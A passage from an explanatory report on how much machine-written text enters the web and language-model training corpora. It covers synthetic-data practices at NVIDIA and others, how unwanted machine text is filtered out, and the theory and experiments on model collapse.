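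Poor search performance makes a machine-text majority less likely. Graphite suspects that it explains the plateau, because publishers who want search traffic have little reason to produce articles that don't rank. This is plausible but untested, since Graphite did not measure how much traffic the articles received. Axios reported Graphite's figures showing that machine-written articles made up 14% of those ranking in Google Search and 18% of those cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search service built on language models. A Google spokesperson told Axios that not all content made with AI counts as spam.

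Search rankings also matter less to the sites where most of the growth is happening. Visokay and colleagues attribute 79% of the rise since late 2021 to the two least central groups of domains, whose owners include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. A content farm loses its income if it loses its search traffic, but a roofer who wants a presentable page to show customers can use a model wherever the page ranks. The machine-generated share could therefore stay flat among articles while rising elsewhere.

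Platform rules have so far done little to limit AI-generated content. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that tracks disinformation, summarises a 2026 investigation of AI-generated images spread around the football World Cup. The investigation found that the platforms' own schemes for paying creators were the main driver, and that the platforms persistently failed to enforce their labelling policies. The case concerns images, but the same conflict between incentives and rules could arise with text on any platform that pays for attention.

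Readers' dislike of machine text seems too mild to have much effect. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, describes a 2024 experiment in which Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi labelled news headlines as AI-generated. The label made headlines seem less accurate, even when they were true or human-written, but only by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for the label "false". Most machine text carries no label, so many readers will not know to avoid it.

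Attitudes may also soften as more people use AI. In the survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 88.3% of infrequent AI users with an opinion agreed with the negative statements about machine text, compared with 76.2% of regular users. The survey compared the two groups at one time, so it doesn't show that using AI changes anyone's mind.

### The supply of human text

Developers may turn to machine text even if the web stays mostly human-written, because they could run short of human text. In June 2024, the research institute Epoch AI projected an 80% probability that language models would use up the effective stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

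Villalobos and colleagues, who made the institute's projection, began with the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. They assumed an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They put Common Crawl at about 130 trillion tokens and the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, at perhaps 3,100 trillion.

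Epoch AI made two adjustments to this raw stock to estimate the effective stock. It judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use only 10% to 40% of the text without losing much performance. But repeating good text was worth as much as having three to five times more of it. These adjustments largely cancel out, and Epoch AI estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

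On the demand side, the largest training corpora in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and corpora had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Four more years of growth at that rate would give 10 trillion × 2.4<sup>4</sup>, or about 330 trillion tokens, which is why the central estimate falls in 2028.

That estimate assumes compute-optimal training, which means choosing the model size and the amount of text that give the best performance for a fixed amount of computing. The usual rule is about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable internal numbers). Developers often overtrain instead: they train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once people are using it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If a developer uses *k* times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, a computing budget of *C* operations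 therefore pays for

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20\,k\,C}{6}}$$

tokens. Overtraining by a factor of 100 thus takes ten times as much text for the same computing, and at a growth rate of 2.4 a year, a tenfold increase brings the date forward by about two and a half years. Epoch AI accordingly expected developers to use up the stock by 2027 if they overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. Meta had overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by a factor of 10.

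In 2022 the team expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock and pushed the date back, after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated collections and that models can learn from the same text several times. Neither finding depended on people writing more text, and better filtering or training methods could delay the date again.

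Some prominent people in the industry have since said that the limit has been reached. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "peak data", and Elon Musk claimed that developers had exhausted all human data for training. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disagrees, noting that developers trained almost all of their models on public web data, which leaves private data largely unused. Epoch AI had considered private messages and thought that developers were unlikely to use them at scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies hold them.

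The public evidence doesn't settle whether the largest developers have reached the limit, because they seldom publish the size of their corpora. Olmo 3's developers do publish theirs. They used 5.93 trillion tokens, well below the projected trend, after filtering out most of their pages. Because of such filtering, developers can run short of good text long before they exhaust the total supply.

Epoch AI named three ways past the limit on human text: synthetic data, learning from images and video, and getting more out of each token. In 2024 it saw reliable gains from synthetic data only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, but it expected spending on all three to rise as human text became scarce.

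If developers reached the limit and their corpora kept growing at the old rate, synthetic data could become the majority within a year. In that time, a corpus would grow from 300 trillion to 720 trillion effective tokens. Human text could supply little more than the first 300 trillion, so if developers filled the gap with synthetic data, it would make up about 58% of the total. However, the old growth rate may not last. Villalobos and colleagues point out that it depended on rapidly increasing computing power, and developers could also use extra computing power to train larger models without adding text.

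## How much machine text developers add on purpose: their own records

Developers began adding synthetic data well before anyone could show that human text had run out. According to published records, two large corpora are 30% and about 46% synthetic, and a smaller one is entirely synthetic. These records cover only part of the industry, because the companies with the strongest models are not known to publish such figures.

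### From synthetic textbooks to reworded web pages

In *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a February 2026 lecture at the University of California, Berkeley, Tramel (2026) traces the practice to Microsoft's Phi models. Tramel works on synthetic data at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Microsoft trained Phi-1 (2023) on about 6 billion tokens of filtered web text and code, plus about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by a language model. About 40% of the training text for Phi-4 (2024), a 14-billion-parameter model, was synthetic, drawn from some 400 billion synthetic tokens.

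Textbooks written from scratch are hard to scale up because someone has to list everything a model should know. A model trained this way also misses things that users take for granted. Microsoft's later Phi corpora combine synthetic text with web pages. Instead of listing topics, NVIDIA took them from the web. Its Nemotron-CC corpus (2024) has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion (30%) are synthetic, mostly reworded web pages.

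### Nemotron 3 Ultra

The most detailed recent record is NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a model released that June. NVIDIA trained the model on 15 trillion tokens chosen mainly for variety, then on 5 trillion chosen mainly for quality. The report gives each data category's share in both phases. The table groups the categories and adds a weighted average.

| Category | First 15 trillion tokens | Last 5 trillion tokens | Whole |
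|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic web text, mostly rephrased pages | 32.7% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Synthetic questions, answers and worked solutions | 14.7% | 17.1% | 15.3% |
| Original web pages | 16.5% | 12.2% | 15.4% |
| Computer code | 16.1% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| PDF documents | 4.9% | 13.2% | 7.0% |
| Mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Languages other than English | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia, academic, legal and other text | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.6% |

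The two synthetic categories make up about 46% of the total, or 9.3 trillion tokens. There is twice as much synthetic web text as text from original web pages.

The model's card, a separate public description, suggests a much lower figure, but it doesn't give the size of every dataset. NVIDIA (2026) lists 226 datasets there and marks the size of many as undisclosed. The synthetic pretraining sets with a stated size total about 1.6 trillion of 14.8 trillion tokens, or 11%. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (NVIDIA, 2025), the report on a smaller model in the same family, describes a single round of rephrasing that produced 2.1 trillion tokens, more than all of those sets combined.

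The card also uses "synthetic" more broadly than the table does. It applies the term to web pages about code and mathematics from which a model only removed menus and other clutter, under instructions to keep the code and formulas. Counting the mathematics category and the code taken from web pages would raise the synthetic share to about 55%, which seems too high because people wrote nearly all of that text. But the 46% also includes some human writing. One of NVIDIA's formats puts a passage from the original page before the generated questions.

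Outsiders cannot determine the exact share. NVIDIA's *Stage 0*, a guide to rebuilding the mix from open data, lists four categories for which it has no ready data. These categories make up 19% of the mix and include all the code.

### SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus

The company PleIAs released SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens, in November 2025. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how researchers at PleIAs and several European universities generated it, mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes questions about a passage, varying the type of question, the imagined user and the language. A second model is given the question, the passage and a related one, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. In a fifth of cases the intended answer is a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. The corpus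 is roughly a thousand times as long as its source passages, which hold about 80 million tokens.

Small models trained on SYNTH do well for their size. They trail Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model trained on far more text, by 4.7 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones. The researchers also trained copies of their 600-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs. The SYNTH version beat both by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones. Part of this lead probably arises because the SYNTH model was trained on questions and answers throughout, while the other two were trained on about 100 million tokens of them at the end.

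The SYNTH models lag well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, such as ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers attribute this to the limited set of sources. Even the largest model uses only about 1 billion parameters for each token, so the results are weak evidence of how a fully synthetic corpus would affect a leading model. SYNTH also depends on human writing, because Wikipedia's editors supplied the facts and the models that generated the text had learned from human text.

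### Developers that publish no figures

According to *It's All Training*, many leading laboratories have built synthetic datasets for pretraining, none of them public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have published the synthetic share of their pretraining corpora. Partial reports exist for some other developers. The same paper lists MiniMax and Kimi, two Chinese model families, among recent releases that rely on rephrasing. Tramel puts the synthetic text used to train Alibaba's Qwen3 at "trillions" of tokens.

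Tramel concludes that leading developers now build their models with synthetic pretraining data. That is plausible, but Tramel's team makes software for generating such data, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run it. The developers who publish detailed records may also use more synthetic data than most, since they have an interest in showing that it works.

### How developers generate the text

Rephrasing supplies the largest volume of the machine text that developers add on purpose. NVIDIA sorts crawled pages by quality, then has a language model rewrite the better ones. In Tramel's example, the original sentence reports that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly one-fifth of it from solar power. The rewrite keeps these facts but says that California's grid produced roughly 285 terawatt-hours that year and that solar supplied close to 20%. NVIDIA obtained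 its 2.1 trillion tokens by applying five different rewriting instructions to pages from 110 crawls.

A model can also distort a page while rewriting it. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, therefore reward the generator for faithfulness during training. The generator receives this reward only if the new text is close enough in meaning to the original, keeps its structure and is at most 25% longer. The length limit discourages the generator from adding new material.

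The second technique turns a document into questions and answers. In one example, Yu and Xiong start with a sentence saying that the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert opinion, originated in the American military in the 1950s and 1960s. Their generator turns the sentence into a question about the method's origin and an answer that gives the place, period and military connection. Another model then checks whether the result is faithful to the source. Its judgments matched the reference labels 95% of the time.

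NVIDIA also generates questions whose answers are not in the source. For example, a model is given a passage about a chemical reaction and writes a hard question about what two particular substances would produce. The model then answers the question without access to the passage. It has to reason from what it learned in training instead of copying, but its answer is not drawn from a human-written document. NVIDIA produced 4.3 million such examples, totaling about 31.7 billion tokens.

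Code translation, the third technique, allows a much stricter check because the developer can run both versions. Suppose a short Python program computes Fibonacci numbers and a model translates it into C++. If the input 10 gives 55 in Python and anything else in C++, the developer discards the translation. Agreement on a few inputs does not prove that a translation is correct, but no comparable test exists for a rephrased essay.

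Developers do not always run the code they generate. NVIDIA translated all the Python files in its collection into C++. It also had a model rewrite the same files in better Python and checked the results for syntax errors and style, but a program can pass those checks and still compute the wrong answer. It applied a stricter test to a much smaller post-training set of 21,000 pairs of programs, in which the second version runs directly on graphics chips. It kept a pair only if the new version compiled and its numerical results matched the original's.

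### Whether rephrased documents should count

Leaving out the synthetic web text would cut Nemotron 3 Ultra's synthetic share from 46% to about 15%. Whether to count that text therefore matters more than any uncertainty in NVIDIA's figures.

The case for counting rephrased documents as machine text is that a language model chose nearly all of their tokens. A new model trained on them picks up the first model's vocabulary, sentence patterns and mistakes. For example, NVIDIA found that some of the models generating its post-training data had produced reasoning that promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed those examples by searching for phrases such as "our values".

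The case against counting rephrased pages as machine text is that their information still comes from people. If a rephrased page keeps its facts, a model trained on it learns what a human author reported. Many people worry that invented or repetitive machine text will crowd out human knowledge, but faithful rephrasing does not do that. It can even give human sources more weight, since a corpus that keeps a well-rated page and adds five rewritings contains its facts six times.

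Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different questions. Rephrased pages count as machine text when the question is about style and wording, but they belong with their sources when it is about whose knowledge a model learns, provided that the rephrasing is faithful and a person wrote the original page. It is becoming less certain that a person wrote the original, since developers also rephrase recent crawls. Developers cannot capture both in a single percentage, so they would do better to report rephrased text separately, as NVIDIA roughly does.

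### What generation costs

Tramel estimates that generating a billion tokens on NVIDIA's H100 chips costs $46 to $87 with a 12-billion-parameter generator like the one used for Nemotron-CC, and $14 to $35 with a 3-billion-parameter generator. On the newer B200 chips, the smaller generator's cost falls to between $0.75 and $3.70. The estimate for 2028 is $0.08 to $0.40. These figures assume that chip rental stays at $2.50 to $3.00 an hour while each generation of chips works ten times faster. That assumption is optimistic, and Tramel works for NVIDIA.

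At the B200 estimate, a trillion rephrased tokens would cost between $750 and $3,700. At the price assumed earlier for articles, $10 per million tokens, they would cost $10 million. Rephrasing is cheaper because it needs only a small model on rented chips.

Tramel also compares generation with training. The total computing for both, in arithmetic operations, is

$$C = 6\,P_{\text{train}}D_{\text{train}} + 2\,P_{\text{gen}}D_{\text{gen}}$$

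where each *P* is a number of parameters and each *D* a number of tokens. Generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model takes about 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens takes about 3.0 × 10<sup>23</sup>, so generation adds 15%.

For larger models the proportion is smaller still. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses only 55 billion per token, and training it on 20 trillion tokens took about 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a generator that uses 22 billion parameters per token, as one of the larger models on NVIDIA's list does, had written all 9.3 trillion synthetic tokens, generation would have added about 6% to that total. The formula leaves out reading the source pages and generating discarded drafts, but these would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Computation hardly restricts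 how much synthetic data a large developer can add. A tighter limit is that more text in the same format eventually stops helping, as Tramel also points out.

### Keeping unwanted machine text out

Developers add machine text of their own, but they also try to keep out the machine text that others have put on the web. Their main tool is the quality filter, which was designed to remove bad text regardless of who wrote it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested such filters on the output of a service that feeds crawlers plausible but deliberately faulty material. The researchers judged that 66.5% of the service's code samples contained fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic. A public pipeline for cleaning code still kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. A trivial change in formatting raised the share of a crawler trap's nonsense pages that survived filtering from 16.4%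 to 91.9%. These pipelines evidently check a document's form far more than its content. Most people who publish machine text don't mean to deceive, as the service's operators do, but ordinary machine text is just as well formed.

Quality filters can let poor text through even when nobody is trying to evade them. NVIDIA machine-translated web pages from nine languages into English and kept those that its quality classifiers rated highly. After training had begun, it found that some of these pages were uninformative, such as adverts and everyday conversations. For the version it released, NVIDIA used a language model as a further check and removed about 10.6% of the tokens, and test results improved slightly.

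Developers could use detectors to look for machine text directly, but commercial ones are expensive at this scale. Checking every page of the August 2026 crawl would cost more than $140 million at the price that He and Govindan give for Pangram. A developer could run a free detector instead and accept more mistakes, but there is little sign that NVIDIA does. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra card lists only a content-safety filter under the heading for tools that identify synthetic data. That filter does not determine whether a machine wrote a text.

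In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose scoring whole collections instead of single documents. They measure how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's probability. The score is the distance between these values and those of a reference sample from before generative AI was widespread. Their first method of setting the threshold flagged clean collections four times as often as intended, and they needed a second clean sample to correct it. Legal, clinical and computer texts are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged because they are repetitive even when people write them.

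The team could not show that removing the flagged text helps, because contamination did not measurably reduce accuracy in a small training test. Removing more text than was contaminated risked doing harm. The experiments used small models and only English text, and whether the results hold for large corpora is unknown.

Provenance records state where each document came from, so no one has to guess about text that a developer generated itself. NVIDIA's card names the source documents and the generator for most of its synthetic pretraining sets, but it lists the model as "Unknown" for several datasets from other companies. Crawled pages usually have no such record.

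A developer can also rely on older archives, since people wrote nearly everything captured before ChatGPT, but these contain nothing about later events. NVIDIA's English pages come from crawls between 2013 and 2025, so older human text dilutes the recent machine text. Its crawled pages in other languages come from only three crawls, made between late 2024 and spring 2025. NVIDIA also filtered these newer pages less effectively than the English ones, using only simple rules because it had no reliable quality classifiers for those languages.

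### A worked example

The share formula given earlier combines these parts. Suppose that a developer starts from a crawl in which 24% of the text is machine-written, the survey estimate for pages in August 2026. Suppose also that its filters keep machine text half as often as human text. This ratio is invented, and the tests above give little reason to expect filters to do so well. The machine share of the filtered web text is then

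$$\frac{0.24 \times 0.5}{0.24 \times 0.5 + 0.76} \approx 0.136$$

or about 14%. Now suppose that the developer makes one third of the corpus synthetic and fills the rest with this web text, which is also an invented mix. The machine share of the whole corpus is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.136 \approx 0.42$$

or about 42%. If the filters kept both kinds of text equally often, the result would be 49%. The developer's own additions therefore matter more here than its filters: adding the synthetic third raises the share by 28 points, while making the filters useless raises it by 7.

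Machine text may already make up half of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training mix, if rephrased text counts. The mix is 46% synthetic, so machine text needs to make up only about 7% of the remainder to reach a majority. Code could supply most of that. Tramel counts 340 billion synthetic tokens in one release of NVIDIA's code collection, which totals 1.7 trillion tokens. If the code in the main category is also 20% synthetic, the machine share rises to about 49%. It would then reach half if about one in twenty of the tokens from original web pages were machine text.

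## What machine text does to models: theory and training experiments

Machine text could harm the models that learn from it in three ways. A model could fail altogether and produce nonsense. It could keep working but improve more slowly than it would with human text. Or it could score well on average while losing rare facts and unusual writing styles. Researchers have used "model collapse" for all of these, so papers that seem to contradict each other often measure different things.

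In experiments, models fail completely when each one is trained almost entirely on the output of the last, but developers can avoid training them this way. Whether machine text slows improvement depends on its kind and amount. The most plausible danger is the loss of rare material, but we have little evidence about this from models of realistic size.

### Total failure

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a chain of language models, each on text written by the one before. They started with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, which gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model was trained on this dataset and generated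 another, and so on.

Training on the real articles improved the first model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 115 to 34 (lower is better). Later models did worse. The team reports a loss in performance of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when no original text was kept, and calls the loss minor when each round included a random 10% of the original. Even without original text, the later models learned part of the task, so their average performance declined but did not fail completely. Some of the output was still nonsense. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture, while the model nine generations later produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

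The mathematical argument for collapse goes further, and a bell curve is enough to show how it works. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, then fit a new normal distribution to them by calculating their mean and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, throw away the old ones, and repeat. A sample's numbers always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average 1% too small. With *n* numbers per round, the expected variance after *t* rounds is

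$$\mathrm{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

For 100 numbers and 100 rounds, this leaves an average of 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of the original variance. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the 1% bias, so the expected variance stays constant, as Ott (2025) notes in the master's thesis *Context Collapse*. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. The random errors multiply from round to round, and a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. The variance eventually dwindles in almost every run, while a few runs with enormous variance keep the average constant.

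How long this takes depends on the sample size. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the spread reaches zero after roughly *n* rounds when each round has *n* samples. A sample of a hundred numbers would therefore lose its variety in about a hundred rounds, and a sample of a billion in about a billion. This mechanism does not threaten the common features of a language, because they appear millions of times in a large corpus.

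The proof also assumes that each round of training uses only the newest model's output, with no data from the original source or earlier rounds. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed a misprint in the statement of this assumption.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the old data stay in the training set and each model's output is added to them. Their mathematical model is linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. A learner fits the weights to *T* real examples, whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then uses the fitted weights to generate *T* new answers with fresh noise, and fits again. The error is the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the true rule. After the first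 round, it is

$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1}$$

If each batch replaces the last, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times *E*<sub>1</sub>, so it grows forever. If the batches accumulate, the error is

$$E_n = E_1\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1$$

The reason is that the newest batch makes up just 1/*i* of the data in round *i*, so its noise moves the fit by 1/*i* as much as it would alone and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. Under replacement, the newest batch is all of the data, so its noise has its full effect every round.

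A larger training set does not help enough if it is entirely synthetic. If each model generates a whole new set as large as the accumulated one would have been, the terms in the sum are 1/*i* instead of 1/*i*², so the total grows slowly but without limit.

In its experiments, *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses an intermediate arrangement in which each round regenerates all the older data and adds one batch of clean data. In the linear model, this gives an error of (*n* + 1)/(2*n*) times the first-round error, *E*<sub>1</sub>, which approaches half of *E*<sub>1</sub> as *n* grows. The table compares these cases with a learner that receives only human data, whose error falls roughly as 1/*n*.

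| What happens to the data each round | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Machine data replace the old data | 10 | 100 |
| A larger set, all machine-made, replaces the old data | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Machine data join the old data | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| A model regenerates the old data, and new human data join them | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| New human data join the old human data | about 0.10 | about 0.01 |

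*Errors are multiples of the first-round error.*

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same contrast in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories totalling 470 million tokens. Over successive rounds, the error on unseen stories rose when newly generated text replaced the earlier training data, and stayed level or fell when the new text was added to that data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the effect of repeated training on model output but not the difference between human and machine text.

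The web resembles accumulation more than replacement, because developers combine old crawls with new ones. The accumulation experiment adds no new human text after the first round, but people continue to publish, so in that respect its conditions are harsher than real ones.

Some parts of the web are closer to the replacement scenario. If site owners rewrite their old pages with language models, a developer who uses only recent crawls never sees the earlier versions. The table suggests that a steady supply of new human text would prevent runaway error even then, but its results are for linear regression, and real language models are far more complicated.

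Most of these experiments also follow a single line of models, trained on their predecessors' output. On the web, models learn from one another's output as well, and according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), few researchers have studied the long-term effects of this.

### Slower improvement

An error with an upper limit can still be much larger than it would be with human data. After 100 rounds, the learner that accumulates machine data has 1.63 times its first-round error, while one given the same amount of human data would have about 1% of that first-round error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so they would not count the learner trained on machine data as collapsed.

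Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, use a stricter definition. They count it as collapse when extra data stop improving the model, and they prove that this can happen even if only a small fraction of the data is synthetic. They too use linear regression, but train the model once on a mixture. A share *p* of the *n* examples is synthetic, with answers that follow a slightly wrong rule. When there are many more examples than inputs, the test error is approximately

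$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2 c^2$$

where *c*² is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the right ones. The first term vanishes as the dataset grows, but the second stays. More data of the same mixture can therefore never bring the error below *p*²*c*².

The abstract's warning that "as little as 1%" of synthetic data can cause collapse is correct in this sense, but the floor at 1% is only *c*²/10,000. Suppose there are 100 inputs and σ² and *c*² both equal 1. With 1% synthetic data, the learner would need a million examples before the floor made up half its error, compared with 10,000 examples at 10%. A developer with trillions of tokens might reach such a floor, but a low floor matters much less than the word "collapse" suggests.

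The result assumes that the synthetic share stays constant as the dataset grows and that the synthetic answers stay wrong by the same amount. If better generators reduce *c*², the floor falls too. The proof also assumes that the real examples come from exactly the distribution on which the model is tested. Any data that deviate from this distribution count as "synthetic", so outdated pages written by people would also create a floor. The team extended the proof to a simplified kind of neural network, but not to language models.

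Its language experiment gives weaker support. The team trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple stories, had it write new ones, and trained further models on mixtures of the two. Even moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement as the training set grew. The researchers only predicted that improvement would eventually level off.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which nobody knows where any single example came from, so developers cannot simply leave out the synthetic ones. In its simplest problem, a learner estimates an average from data that arrive in rounds. In each round, a share α of the new data is centred on the learner's previous estimate, and the rest on the true average.

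If the learner averages everything it has received, its squared error after *t* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* as long as α is at most one half, the same rate as with human data apart from a constant factor. Above one half, the error shrinks only as 1/*t*<sup>2(1−α)</sup>. At 75% machine data, 100 rounds reduce it to about 27% of its first-round value, compared with 1% for human data. In this model, then, improvement slows once machine text is a majority of newly added data. Graphite's estimate that half of new English articles are machine-written is therefore closer to the relevant share than a figure for a whole crawl.

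None of these results addresses whether machine text might be more useful for training than the web pages it joins. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. It compared ordinary web text with rephrased web pages and with "textbooks" written from scratch by a language model. Each model was judged by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text.

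At the larger training sizes, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rephrased text had no such advantage. The textbooks did worse than the rephrased text. A model trained only on textbooks had a clearly higher loss than one trained on web text, and a mixture with 67% textbooks also did worse than web text. A mixture with 33% textbooks did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

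| Type of synthetic text | Best share found in the mixture |
|---|---|
| Pages rephrased in a clear, encyclopedic style | About 30% at every size tested |
| Pages rephrased as questions and answers | About 50% for small models and datasets, falling towards 30% for larger ones |
| Textbooks written from scratch | Often under 5% for small models and datasets, rising with size |

An 8-billion-parameter model wrote better training text than a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its encyclopedic rewrites were worse.

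The rephrasing results show that synthetic text does not always slow a model's learning. They are compatible with the theorem in *Strong Model Collapse*, because the web text in these experiments did not come from the same distribution as the test texts. The generator had also been trained on a large separate corpus, so it could add information that the smaller models' web pages lacked. In a chain where each model is trained on the previous one's output, the generator has no such outside information to add.

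Leading developers may see a smaller speed-up. The web text in the experiments was unfiltered, so part of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which developers already do in other ways. Synthetic text also looked less favourable as models grew than as datasets grew. The experiments covered a single round of training, and a lower loss does not guarantee that a model knows more facts.

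### Rare facts and styles

A model can lose rare material long before its average performance suffers. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often each word appears in a corpus, and then generates a new corpus of the same size. A word that appeared *k* times in the original has a probability of about *e*<sup>−*k*</sup> of being missing from the new one. That is 37% for a word that appeared once, 5% for one that appeared three times, and 0.005% for one that appeared ten times. A model trained only on the new corpus cannot recover the missing words.

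Suresh and colleagues show that when each model trains only on the previous model's output, the time before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original data, so rare words tend to disappear first. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses only the rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

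Real models do not copy word frequencies exactly, and the way they generate text can speed up the loss. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to pass over unusual ones. In the TinyStories experiments, lowering the temperature, which makes a model favour probable words more strongly, made the error rise faster under replacement.

Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases to force variety, but this did not solve the problem, and perplexity doubled. Later models in their chains produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also introduced errors that it would never have made.

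Standard tests can miss the early stage. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) tracks predictive entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In chains of models with no safeguards, entropy fell well before the usual test scores got worse, and every run later failed severely. The narrowing can also be much milder. One experiment in *SIGMA* (2026) restarted each round from the same base model, so that damage could not build up inside the model itself. Output variety declined slightly but steadily over 50 rounds.

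Keeping the old data may not protect every detail. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the models still produced the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories, and their error rose slowly. Error did not rise in the team's language experiments, but these measured average error on children's stories, which contain few rare facts to lose.

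Amin and colleagues show how a mistake about a rare case can become permanent even while correct human data keep arriving. In their example, a learner sorts examples into two classes, and one kind of example occurs once in *n* on average. In a first batch of *n* examples with correct labels, the rare kind is missing about 37% of the time, and the learner then has to guess its class. If the guess is wrong, every machine-made label for that kind repeats the mistake in the next round, while human labels contradict it.

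Standard training picks the rule that agrees with the most labels. If the model produces a share α of the new labels, and α is above one half, there is a probability of 2α − 1 that wrong labels will immediately and permanently outnumber correct ones. This probability is 20% when α is 0.6 and 50% when α is 0.75.

The team also found algorithms that eventually learn the right answer as long as the machine share is below 100%. The better algorithm compares each new label with the answer the previous model would have given. Where the two differ, the label must have come from a person. This works only if the learner has the previous model and knows the machine share. On the web, thousands of pages by different models mix with human ones and nothing marks which are which, so developers cannot apply the method directly.

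This argument depends on machine text's share of the pages about the rare subject itself. Machine text could make up most of the new pages about an obscure illness or a small town even if people still wrote most of the web. If the models that wrote those pages shared an error, pages repeating it could outnumber the few human pages that contradicted it.

There is little direct evidence on how machine text affects models' knowledge of facts. Myakala and colleagues cite earlier work in which fluency and factual accuracy diverged as language models learned from one another's output. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly narrower range of words than web text, but the wider vocabulary of web text did not produce better models by their measure. They measured how well models predicted text on average, so a model could have forgotten many obscure facts without much effect on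 its score.

### Crawls from before and after ChatGPT

Laboratory experiments control how much machine text a model receives, but real crawls mix old pages, new human pages and the output of many models, so training on crawls from different years is a more realistic test. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, did this with three public corpora, including FineWeb-Edu, which covers 2013 to 2025. For each year of each corpus, they trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens, then tested it on text from every year.

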